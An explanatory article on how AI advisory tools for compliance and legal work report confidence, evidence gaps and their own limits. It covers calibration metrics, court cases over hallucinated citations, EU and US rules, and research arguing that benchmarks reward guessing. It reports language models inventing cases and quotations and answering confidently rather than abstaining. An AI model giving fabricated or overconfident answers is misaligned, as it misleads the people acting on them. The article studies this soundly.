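# Epistemic Transparency in AI Advisory Tools: Reporting Confidence, Evidence Gaps and the Limits of What a System Knows

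## What a confidence level and an evidence gap are

An AI advisory tool uses a language model to answer questions that a person or organisation will act on. For example, a compliance officer may ask whether a reporting rule covers a new product, an auditor may ask whether a password policy meets a security standard, or a benefits office may ask whether a claimant qualifies. Epistemic transparency means that each answer comes with an accurate statement of how likely it is to be right, what evidence it lacks and what the tool cannot determine.

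The language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment from the question and the words so far. Its knowledge stops at its training date, so many tools add retrieval, in which software searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning When Not to Decide* that this suits legal work because the tool can fetch the statutes and official guidance that govern a case instead of relying on the law the model learned in training. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026) sets a stricter target for compliance tools, which must find every article that governs the question and tie each claim to its rule. Even with retrieval, the model still writes a plausible continuation, and it can write a hallucination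 (a plausible statement that is false or has no support in the sources) in the same assured prose as a sound answer.

### Three separate reports

In one test case that Afane and colleagues built using training materials from Colorado's labour department, a claimant for unemployment benefit quit within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the job pays $32 to $38. Under Colorado's rules, the adjudicator has to determine whether the cut was unreasonable, and whether the claimant objected and did not accept the new terms. The file contains nothing about an objection. It also doesn't show whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, which the adjudicator has to consider.

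A transparent tool would make three reports on this file.

- The **confidence level** is the stated probability, in a number or in words, that a particular answer or claim is correct. The tool might put 95% on the claim that these two requirements govern the case.
- An **evidence gap** is a fact, document or authority that the answer needs and the tool does not have. Here it is the objection, and the reach of the pay cut.
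- The **limit of the tool** is whatever it cannot determine even with a full file. Whether a cut of $10 is "unreasonable" is a judgement that the law gives to the adjudicator.

None of these follows from the others. Afane and colleagues point out that calibration research deals with how sure a model should be given the available information, while whether there is enough information to answer at all has to be settled first. They gave four AI products the same legal materials and 250 questions, more than half of which lacked a critical fact. The products were right on 84 to 90% of the complete cases. On the incomplete ones, they recognised the gap only 8 to 30% of the time, 15% on average, and otherwise declared the claimant eligible or ineligible. Newer models have since come out, and the researchers created the gaps by deleting facts from complete scenarios, whereas real files are messier.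 Still, the products tested could apply a rule well when they had all the facts, yet usually failed to notice when one was missing.

The word "transparency" also refers to two other subjects, interpretability research and disclosure. Interpretability research explains how a model computes its output. For example, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) searches a network's activations for a direction associated with declining to answer. A developer may use that, but the benefits officer learns nothing from it about the case under review. Disclosure means notifying readers that AI wrote the text, and the notice is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

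### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence level of 95%, and 57 of those are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence level of 50%, and 20 of those are correct.

This tool is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. It was right on 57 of the 60 answers marked 95% and on 20 of the 40 marked 50%. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) writes this condition as P[Y = 1 | f(x) = r] = r for every value r that the tool gives out, where f(x) is the confidence level and Y = 1 means a right answer. If only 45 of the 60 answers marked 95% had been right, the tool would have been overconfident, because its accuracy on them would have been 75%. Recalibration corrects such scores by comparing them with results on questions whose answers are known. After recalibration, the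 tool would print 75% on those answers.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values. It is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. For the tool above, this is about 80%. Researchers call this measure the AUROC (or AUC) and usually write it as a decimal, here 0.80, where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss and 1.00 is perfect separation. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return decisions of a fixed type, found values between 0.80 and 0.96. Psychologists call the same property metacognitive sensitivity, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) uses that term for both people and language models.

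If the tool answers only when its confidence is above a threshold of 90%, it answers 60 questions and abstains on 40. Abstention here means declining to answer because the tool doesn't know the answer well enough. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to include refusals on grounds of safety or values and half-refusals such as a disclaimer followed by a guess. Coverage, the share of questions the tool answers, falls from 100% to 60%, and the number of wrong answers that reach the user falls from 23 to 3. If the tool passes the other 40 questions to a person, along with the reason for doubt, this is called referral.

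A second tool gives the same 100 answers and marks each one 77%. Since 77 of them are right, it too is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone decide which answers to check. A threshold below 77% lets all 23 errors through, and a threshold above 77% stops every answer, including the 77 correct ones. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) calls such a score "perfectly calibrated, but barely informative".

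In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated the experiment with 100,000 questions of random difficulty and ten answers to each. An estimator that always gave the average, 0.5, had a calibration error of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. A second estimator, which used only the question's difficulty and ignored the answer, is more troubling. It had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, both of which would pass for good results. Yet such a tool would give the same confidence to "yes, the rule applies" and "no, it does not" as answers to the same question.

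A tool can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. If it marks every right answer 99% and every wrong one 98%, it has perfect discrimination but is badly overconfident whenever it is wrong. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses two-answer examples to show that calibration and discrimination are logically independent. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), poor calibration makes the user misread the score, while a complete lack of discrimination makes the score uninformative.

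Calibration is also a property of a set of questions, not a single answer, so an average can hide poor calibration on some of them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* reports that one multilingual model had a calibration error of 0.045 over all its Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times. A buyer who sees only the overall figure for a compliance tool cannot tell whether the tool is poorly calibrated on filing deadlines.

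### Where the doubt comes from

A confidence level works very well when the rule is settled, the file is complete, and the only doubt is whether the model has read and applied the material correctly. In that situation there is a right answer, and someone can count how often the tool reaches it. But much of the doubt in compliance work has other sources.

| Source of doubt | Example | What would settle it | Can a probability express it? |
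|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact about the client | Whether the claimant objected to the pay cut | Asking the client | Yes, but the user needs the question more than the odds |
| Missing or outdated source | An amendment newer than the document collection | Adding the document | Only as an average over many answers |
| Conflicting sources | Two guidance notes with different deadlines | The date and rank of each note, if one replaces the other | Yes if one note is wrong; no if both can stand |
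| Question outside the tool's scope | A Texas claim put to a tool built for Colorado | A different tool, or a person | No, because no test results stand behind the number |
| Unsettled law | A point on which appeal judges divide | A ruling or new legislation | Only as a forecast of what a court will do |

When a file doesn't show whether the claimant objected, the tool should report that as a question, because the claimant knows the answer and it would settle the case. If 70% of claimants in similar files had objected, the tool could instead use that rate to estimate the chance of eligibility. Such estimates might even be well calibrated over a thousand files, but they would leave out a fact that this claimant could supply.

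Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into epistemic, which more knowledge would reduce, and aleatoric, which it would not. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division does not hold in conversation, because a follow-up question can make irreducible uncertainty reducible. Their example of missing context is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film was released without naming a country. They also cite other researchers who found similar ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries. It is more practical for an advisory tool to sort doubts by what would remove them, as the table does.

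A missing source is harder to report, because the tool has no direct way to detect what its collection lacks. This is a constant risk in regulation, where the conditions that govern an obligation are routinely stated apart from the obligation itself, as *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. Retrieval can therefore return the duty and miss the exemption. A more accurate model does not necessarily help. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested mostly older models, found that higher accuracy went together with worse abstention on questions that a model could not answer because its training had ended too early. A developer can measure an average error rate by deliberately removing documents and counting the resulting errors. For a single answer, the useful report states which documents the collection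 holds and up to what date, without giving a probability.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) classifies conflicts between sources, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) counts each type in the accompanying dataset of 458 web-search questions. The sources agree on 161 questions. On 62 they differ because the answer changed over time, and on 5 because a source is wrong. These 67 questions have a right answer, so a confidence level makes sense for them. On 115 questions the sources give different answers that can all be correct, often because the question leaves something out, and on another 115 they present opposing views on a contested matter. For these 230 questions, a percentage beside one of the answers would mislead. The proportions may differ for rulebooks, but each type of conflict has a counterpart there, such as a superseded circular, a deadline that differs by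 firm size, or two authorities that read the same clause differently.

A question can also fall outside a tool's scope, which is the jurisdiction, subject and period that its maker chose and tested it on. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) separates knowledge a particular model lacks from knowledge no human has. Scope is a narrower limit than either. Calibration holds only for the population of questions on which it was measured, so if a tool was tested on Colorado questions, nobody knows how often its 80% confidence answers are correct for Texas. The tool should report that a Texas question is outside its scope, even though the model may well answer it correctly.

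### What a probability cannot express

The case against numbers is strongest in unsettled law. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Royal Statistical Society journal *RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*, makes that case. It separates epistemic uncertainty, a gap in knowledge that more information could fill, from hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises because people can legitimately interpret one situation in several ways. It counts ethical uncertainty, which arises because human values are unfinished, as a kind of hermeneutic uncertainty. It makes sense to tell a physician that a bacterial infection is 70% likely. But no percentage can answer the same physician's question about whether a patient's frequent visits and shifting complaints point to abuse at home, and what to write in the notes.

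In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where one can calculate the probabilities, and uncertainty, where one cannot. Delacroix and colleagues add a third category, where the question is whether a probability is the right way to express the judgement at all. Their position paper reports no experiment, and its worked cases come from medicine and teaching. Applying the category to compliance is an inference, but a small one, since statutes contain many terms, such as "reasonable" and "good cause", that someone has to interpret.

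Lawyers do give odds on how a court will rule, and there may later be a ruling to check the forecast against. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) ran a similar test using 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. It put each question 20 times to three leading models of 2024, at the settings that should make output most repeatable. Claude 3.5 changed sides at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Agreement with the court ranged from 46 to 54%, close to chance. Yet a legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed because the model had weighed the interests differently.

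Newer models may well be steadier, but that would not remove the difficulty. Forecasts near 50% could be perfectly calibrated on such cases and still leave out what a client most needs to know, which is that both positions have respectable arguments and that the outcome depends on one contestable standard. Sometimes there will be nothing to check a forecast against. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) argues that certain legal outcomes are unknowable because they depend on interventions that could have gone differently. It uses European Court of Human Rights data to show that models' predictions change with the method used to fill in the unknown outcomes. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes how a court may reason by analogy, fall back on general principles or dismiss the claim when a gap in the law leaves no rule on the point. Describing these three options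 gives a client something to act on, which an average over them hardly does.

So the forecast is useful, provided that the tool labels it as a forecast of what a court will decide and not as the probability that a reading of the law is correct. Numbers also work better when the reader is another program because, as Kirchhof and colleagues concede, software can compare a number with a threshold far more easily than it can interpret a paragraph. For human readers they expect more from words, which can set out the competing answers, the reason for the doubt and the information that would reduce it. This is not yet a finding, and they add that the explanation has to reflect the model's actual state, not list possibilities that often appeared in similar training examples.

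The condition is hard to meet. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models asked to identify the source of their uncertainty tended to attribute it to an ambiguous question and seldom to their own lack of ability. A user who trusts that diagnosis will keep rewording a clear question that the model can't answer.

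## Why compliance work needs stated uncertainty more than confident answers

Few organisations can check every answer an advisory tool gives. They check some and act on the rest, so a confidence level is useful largely because it helps reviewers decide which answers to check.

Suppose two tools answer the same 100 compliance questions and each gets 80 right. A reviewer has time to check 30 answers from each. The first tool gives every answer without indicating any uncertainty, so the reviewer picks 30 at random. Those 30 contain about 6 of the 20 errors, and the other 14 or so reach people who will act on them. The second tool flags 30 answers as doubtful, and these include 15 of its 20 errors. The reviewer checks those 30 and corrects the 15 errors, leaving 5 uncorrected.

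The two tools would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test. To do as well as the second tool with the same 30 random checks, the first would have to answer about 93 out of 100 questions correctly instead of 80. It would then make 7 errors, and the reviewer would find about 2 of them.

These figures are plausible. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate of legal research tools with retrieval at 17 to 33%, although current tools may do better. The second tool flags 75% of its wrong answers and leaves 81% of its right ones unflagged. The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of those two rates, here 0.78, which is slightly below the range *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found.

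### When the advantage disappears

The example assumes that a check always finds the error, that the reviewer can check only some of the answers, and that the flags are informative. The table changes these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Errors that pass, flat tool | Errors that pass, flagging tool |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 | 5 |
| A check finds only four errors in five | about 15 | 8 |
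| The reviewer can check 60 answers | 8 | about 3 |
| The reviewer can check all 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The 30 flagged answers contain 6 errors | 14 | 14 |
| The 30 flagged answers contain 3 errors | 14 | 17 |

Careless checking narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The gap closes when the reviewer can check everything, or when the flagged answers are wrong no more often than the rest. If 6 of the 30 flagged answers are wrong and the other 70 have the same 20% error rate, the reviewer might as well choose which answers to check at random.

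Flags can also be worse than useless, as in the last row. This could happen if a tool's document collection is out of date. The passages on an amended rule would all contain the old wording, so the tool would find no conflict and would not flag its wrong answer.

The example also assumes that all errors cost the same. If the 15 flagged errors would cost $1,000 each and the 5 unflagged ones are missed filing deadlines that cost $20,000 each, the second tool lets through $100,000 of losses. Random checking of the same answers would let through about $80,500 on average, because it would catch some of the missed deadlines. A buyer should therefore ask which kinds of error go unflagged, as well as how many.

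A reviewer who checks only flagged answers will never find out how often the unflagged ones are wrong. Using 25 of the 30 checks on flagged answers and 5 on random unflagged ones would let about 7 errors through instead of 5. But after 20 such batches, the reviewer would have checked 100 unflagged answers, enough for a rough estimate of their error rate.

### What confident errors have cost

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights, and the airline later refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution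 Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't prove that a language model invented the policy. Still, the chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer, and a tool that compared the two could have found the contradiction.

The origin of the error is also uncertain in the best-known English case, the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers for a man challenging the council cited five legal authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that nobody has established who or what created them, though many suspect AI. Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. According to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake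 cases" judicial review* (2025), a second hearing on 23 May 2025 focused on whether to start contempt proceedings. The court decided against doing so but referred the lawyers to their regulators.

Consultants have paid for such errors too. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited academic work that does not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal judge. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of a language model and kept the recommendations. Because of the false references in the original, readers could not tell how well supported those recommendations were.

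Knowing that some of a tool's output is wrong helps little without knowing which parts, as a Louisiana case from May 2026 shows. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot, Claude, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

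The consequences of an error also vary with how the lawyer responds once it is discovered. The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026) presents Adam Feldman's review of 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Nearly every serious error led to serious consequences, but serious consequences were markedly less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the error, and more common when the lawyer misled the court or blamed someone else. The review shows only an association, and lawyers with more to hide may also have made worse errors.

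### How many court cases there are

Counts of such cases usually come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It held 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,600 by June 2026, according to The Straits Times. The software vendor Vaquill gives the total on 10 October 2026 as 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. A compliance memo that no judge reads would never appear in it, so the number of cases is very weak evidence of how often advisory tools are wrong.

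Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed a real case and 20% were false quotations. Searching a case-law database will expose an invented case, but not a misdescription of a real one. Recorded fines had passed $1.15 million, which doesn't include the time courts and opponents spent looking for the cases.

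The trend in 2026 is less clear than the total. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's research, which found fewer cases worldwide in both the second and third quarters. Legal Reader describes the problem as accelerating, because the 574 US cases in the first half of 2026 already exceeded the 526 in all of 2025. Both claims can be true, since a half-year total can be a record even if its second quarter was lower than its first.

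The database's running total shows no obvious slowdown. The US count rose by 376 in about four months, from 1,116 in June to 1,492 on 10 October, which is close to the monthly pace of the first half. However, the database is crowd-sourced, and a decision may enter it long after the court issued it. The running total therefore mixes old decisions with new ones, and the latest quarter may look low until late reports come in. The fall is possible, but confirming it would take a count by date of decision, repeated some months from now. Even a confirmed fall could mean that lawyers had begun to check their citations while the tools were no more reliable than before.

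### What the rules require

The rules below mostly concern what a vendor must disclose about the system as a whole. None of them requires a tool to attach a confidence level to each answer.

In the European Union, the relevant provisions are Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act, which apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the provider's instructions for use must state the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. For an advisory tool, an out-of-date document collection seems to be such a circumstance. The Commission's *Article 15* page repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

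Both tools in the example could declare the same figure, 80%, and satisfy that duty. Article 13 also requires, more broadly, that a system be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A tool that states its 20 wrong answers exactly like its 80 right ones arguably fails this requirement. But the text does not mention confidence in individual answers, and a provider could try to comply through better instructions alone.

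Many advisory tools will fall outside these articles. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on justice, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. European Commission guidance gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims. A company's compliance assistant doesn't fit that description, although it could be high-risk under another entry, such as those on employment or credit assessment. Annex III also lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a European counterpart of the unemployment tool in the Colorado example would probably be covered.

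The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets their start dates at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. A system already on the market when the duties start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

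US federal procurement policy addresses uncertainty more directly. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), is mainly about ideological bias, but its "truth-seeking" principle requires language models bought by federal agencies to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Any later solicitation for a language model must include contract terms on the principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these terms to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office's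 director decides otherwise.

An agency must request only four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides and a way for users to report problems. It can also request the system's standing instructions for handling information that is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation, and benchmark scores that compare the model's honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Those scores would be the most useful item for a buyer of an advisory tool. Because they are optional, a vendor could supply every mandatory document without showing that its tool ever acknowledges uncertainty when it should.

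FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, discusses AI hallucination in its 2026 oversight report and suggests testing, monitoring and human review. Its oversight reports create no new legal requirements, but firms already have a duty to supervise their business, whether or not they use AI.

### Whether hedging shifts liability to the user

One objection to stated uncertainty is that it mainly protects the vendor. If every answer comes with a warning, the vendor can blame any loss on the user who ignored it.

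The law partly supports this objection. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was careless, and that relying on the statement was reasonable. If the chatbot had added that it could not confirm whether claims after travel were allowed, its answer would have been less misleading and relying on it less reasonable, so Moffatt might well have lost.

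But Moffatt would also have been less likely to need a tribunal. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the agent mentioned the rule on late claims. A warning about that rule would have given Moffatt a reason to ask about it during the call. A specific warning may move some of the risk to the user, but it also gives the user a chance to avoid the loss.

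A general notice that AI can make mistakes offers no such chance, because it applies equally to every answer. The tribunal's reasoning suggests that such a notice may not protect the vendor much either. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The decision has limited authority, since it did not come from a court, as Business Law Today points out, and the tribunal did not consider a disclaimer in the chat. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but failed to produce them, so the tribunal did not decide whether they would have protected it.

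The objection is weaker for professional users, since they are already responsible for what they file. The Louisiana judge wrote, "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." UNC Law Library describes new court rules that require a filing to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers have that duty however sure the tool sounds, and flags make it easier to fulfil. Flags also create a record. Feldman advises lawyers to preserve their prompts and outputs once they discover an error, and a lawyer would find it hard to explain a saved output showing a flag they had ignored.

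To test whether a vendor is hedging to protect itself, a buyer can count the flagged answers and the errors among them. Suppose a vendor flags 90 of 100 answers, and these include 19 of the 20 errors. The vendor can claim to have warned about 95% of its mistakes. But a reviewer who can check only 30 of the flagged answers will find about 6 errors, roughly as many as they would find by checking 30 of the 100 answers at random. A contract could therefore limit the share of answers that a tool may flag and require the vendor to report how often the unflagged ones are wrong.

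### Whether clients need a decision instead

The other common objection is that a client has to act. A company must decide whether to file a report, and "it depends" doesn't help it decide.

A tool can recommend an action and still state its uncertainty, which the client needs in order to decide. Suppose the tool is 80% confident that a reporting rule does not cover a new product. If filing takes an afternoon and a missed report brings a heavy fine, the company should file anyway. If filing would delay the launch by six months, the company may prefer to accept the risk or pay for a legal opinion. A flat "no" would lead the company not to file in either case. The consequences of each kind of error should determine how much confidence is enough.

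A tool can state uncertainty without hedging every answer. The second tool in the example leaves 70 answers unflagged, and about 93% of those are right. The objection does apply to a tool that qualifies every answer or expresses doubt in words its readers ignore or misunderstand.

Stated uncertainty is also needed where nobody is available to resolve the doubt. LawDistrict found that 60% of the US cases involved people who represented themselves. These people have no reviewer with time for 30 checks, and "consult a lawyer" is little help to someone who can't afford one. They need the flag to come with a step they can take, such as looking up the cited case on the court's website and leaving it out of the filing if it isn't there.

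## Why language models fill gaps with plausible text

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and avoid false or harmful answers. According to the most developed account of hallucination, pretraining makes invented answers likely, and the tests that developers use afterwards favour models that guess. This account comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, and its preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

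### What next-word prediction rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to text that resembles its training text, which has no labels showing which statements are true. Models learn spelling and grammar well this way because both follow patterns, but people's birthdays don't follow a pattern. A model can learn that a date comes after "was born on" without having seen the right date. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

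False statements in the training text make matters worse, but errors would occur even if every training statement were true. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. A language model can take this test without further training. It marks a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Their first theorem is then

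err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. When invalid statements far outnumber valid ones and δ is small, err is at least about twice err_iiv.

The factor of two comes from how the test is composed. Each false statement accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model marks one as valid, it must generate that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its weight in the test. The model can also err by rejecting true statements because it gives them too little probability. A calibrated model gives its low-probability statements as much total probability as the training text does, so most of the probability missing from the true ones must go to false ones.

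For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and each date's probability, 1/365, falls just below it. The model therefore rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

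Calibration has a narrower meaning here than it does for an advisory tool's stated confidence. The term δ measures the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the probability its training text gives them. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because a large δ would mean that simply rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its predictions, and training would already have made that change. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would look nothing like its training text, so δ would be large.

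The preprint describes hallucination as inevitable only for pretrained models, because post-training can break the calibration that the theorem depends on. A question-answering database that replied "I don't know" to everything outside its contents would never hallucinate.

### The floor set by facts that appear once

The theorem leads to a prediction about facts with no pattern behind them. Kalai and colleagues consider questions whose answers are random and independent of each other, as birthdays roughly are. Let s be the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. Then, with at least 99% probability,

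err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.

In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a pretrained model's guaranteed minimum error rate on birthday facts is 20% minus other terms that depend on the number of examples, N. With perfect calibration, that minimum is about 18% for 100 million examples and under 8% for one million.

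The share of facts that appear only once in the training text estimates how often a new question will concern a fact the text never stated, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large sample appear only once, many other people's birthdays probably do not appear at all. The model could still memorise every once-seen fact. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the training text containing no information about the unseen answers. It is as if someone chose them at random after training, so no method can judge them better than chance. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model that memorises everything it has seen and guesses on the rest, and its error rate is close to the lower bound set by the proof.

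A calibrated model says "I don't know" about unseen facts only as often as such answers appear in its training text. Adding more of them would therefore lower the error rate somewhat, but the model would still guess whenever the text it imitates would have contained an answer.

The theorem assumes that the training examples contain no errors, that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that facts are arbitrary, but relaxing that assumption can reduce errors. A filing deadline, for example, is less arbitrary than a birthday, since regulators tend to choose periods such as 30 or 90 days. A model that has never seen a small regulator's circular could guess "30 days" and be right fairly often, but the reader would have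 little reason to suspect a wrong guess.

### Why the theorem doesn't explain invented citations

Citations to non-existent cases made up more than half the errors in LawDistrict's analysis of court filings. The predicted minimum error rate does not explain these citations well, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Many writers mention the same published work, so few references should appear only once in training text. The predicted minimum should therefore be low, yet models have often invented references.

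They suggest that a neural network represents such information poorly and is less reliable than a database of titles would be. In a clearer example of poor representation from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word in fragments, such as "EEP" and "SEE", so the individual letters are not directly available to it. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

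The paper doesn't test this explanation on references, so for them it remains a suggestion. It does fit the other common citation error, where a real case name appears with the wrong court, year or holding. A network trained on all the correct details may still combine them incorrectly.

### Why post-training leaves the habit in place

Post-training has reduced hallucination considerably and could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, hold back further progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday therefore expects 1/365 of a point from guessing and none from abstaining. However unsure the model is, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. This remains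 true for models that can search, whenever the search fails to find the answer.

The paper surveys ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. They cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. But "I don't know" might still earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing a hallucination might earn 5 or 6.

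The survey is small and more than a year old, and leaderboards change quickly. It also leaves out many specialised tests. For example, Stanford's HELM collection includes a bias test in which "I don't know" is often the right answer, but the leaderboard in the survey does not use that test.

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark to show what accuracy scores don't measure. The last two rows of the table follow from their results.

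| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, among the questions answered | 43% | 21% |
| Points per 100 questions if each error costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the same pattern in a separate run, taken from the GPT-5 documentation, with error rates of 26% for GPT-5-mini and 75% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini still has a negative score in the last row, so a model that answered nothing would have scored higher. How often GPT-5-mini abstains also depends on the instructions. When the researchers told it that guessing carried no penalty, it answered almost everything and got 76.7% wrong.

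The comparison illustrates the incentive but doesn't prove that benchmarks cause hallucination. It also counts partly against the argument, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained more and scored slightly lower on this test than an older model, so developers can evidently resist the incentive. In its own summary, which is more cautious than the paper's title, OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

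### Experiments that change the reward

Stronger evidence comes from researchers who change the reward during training and observe the result. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

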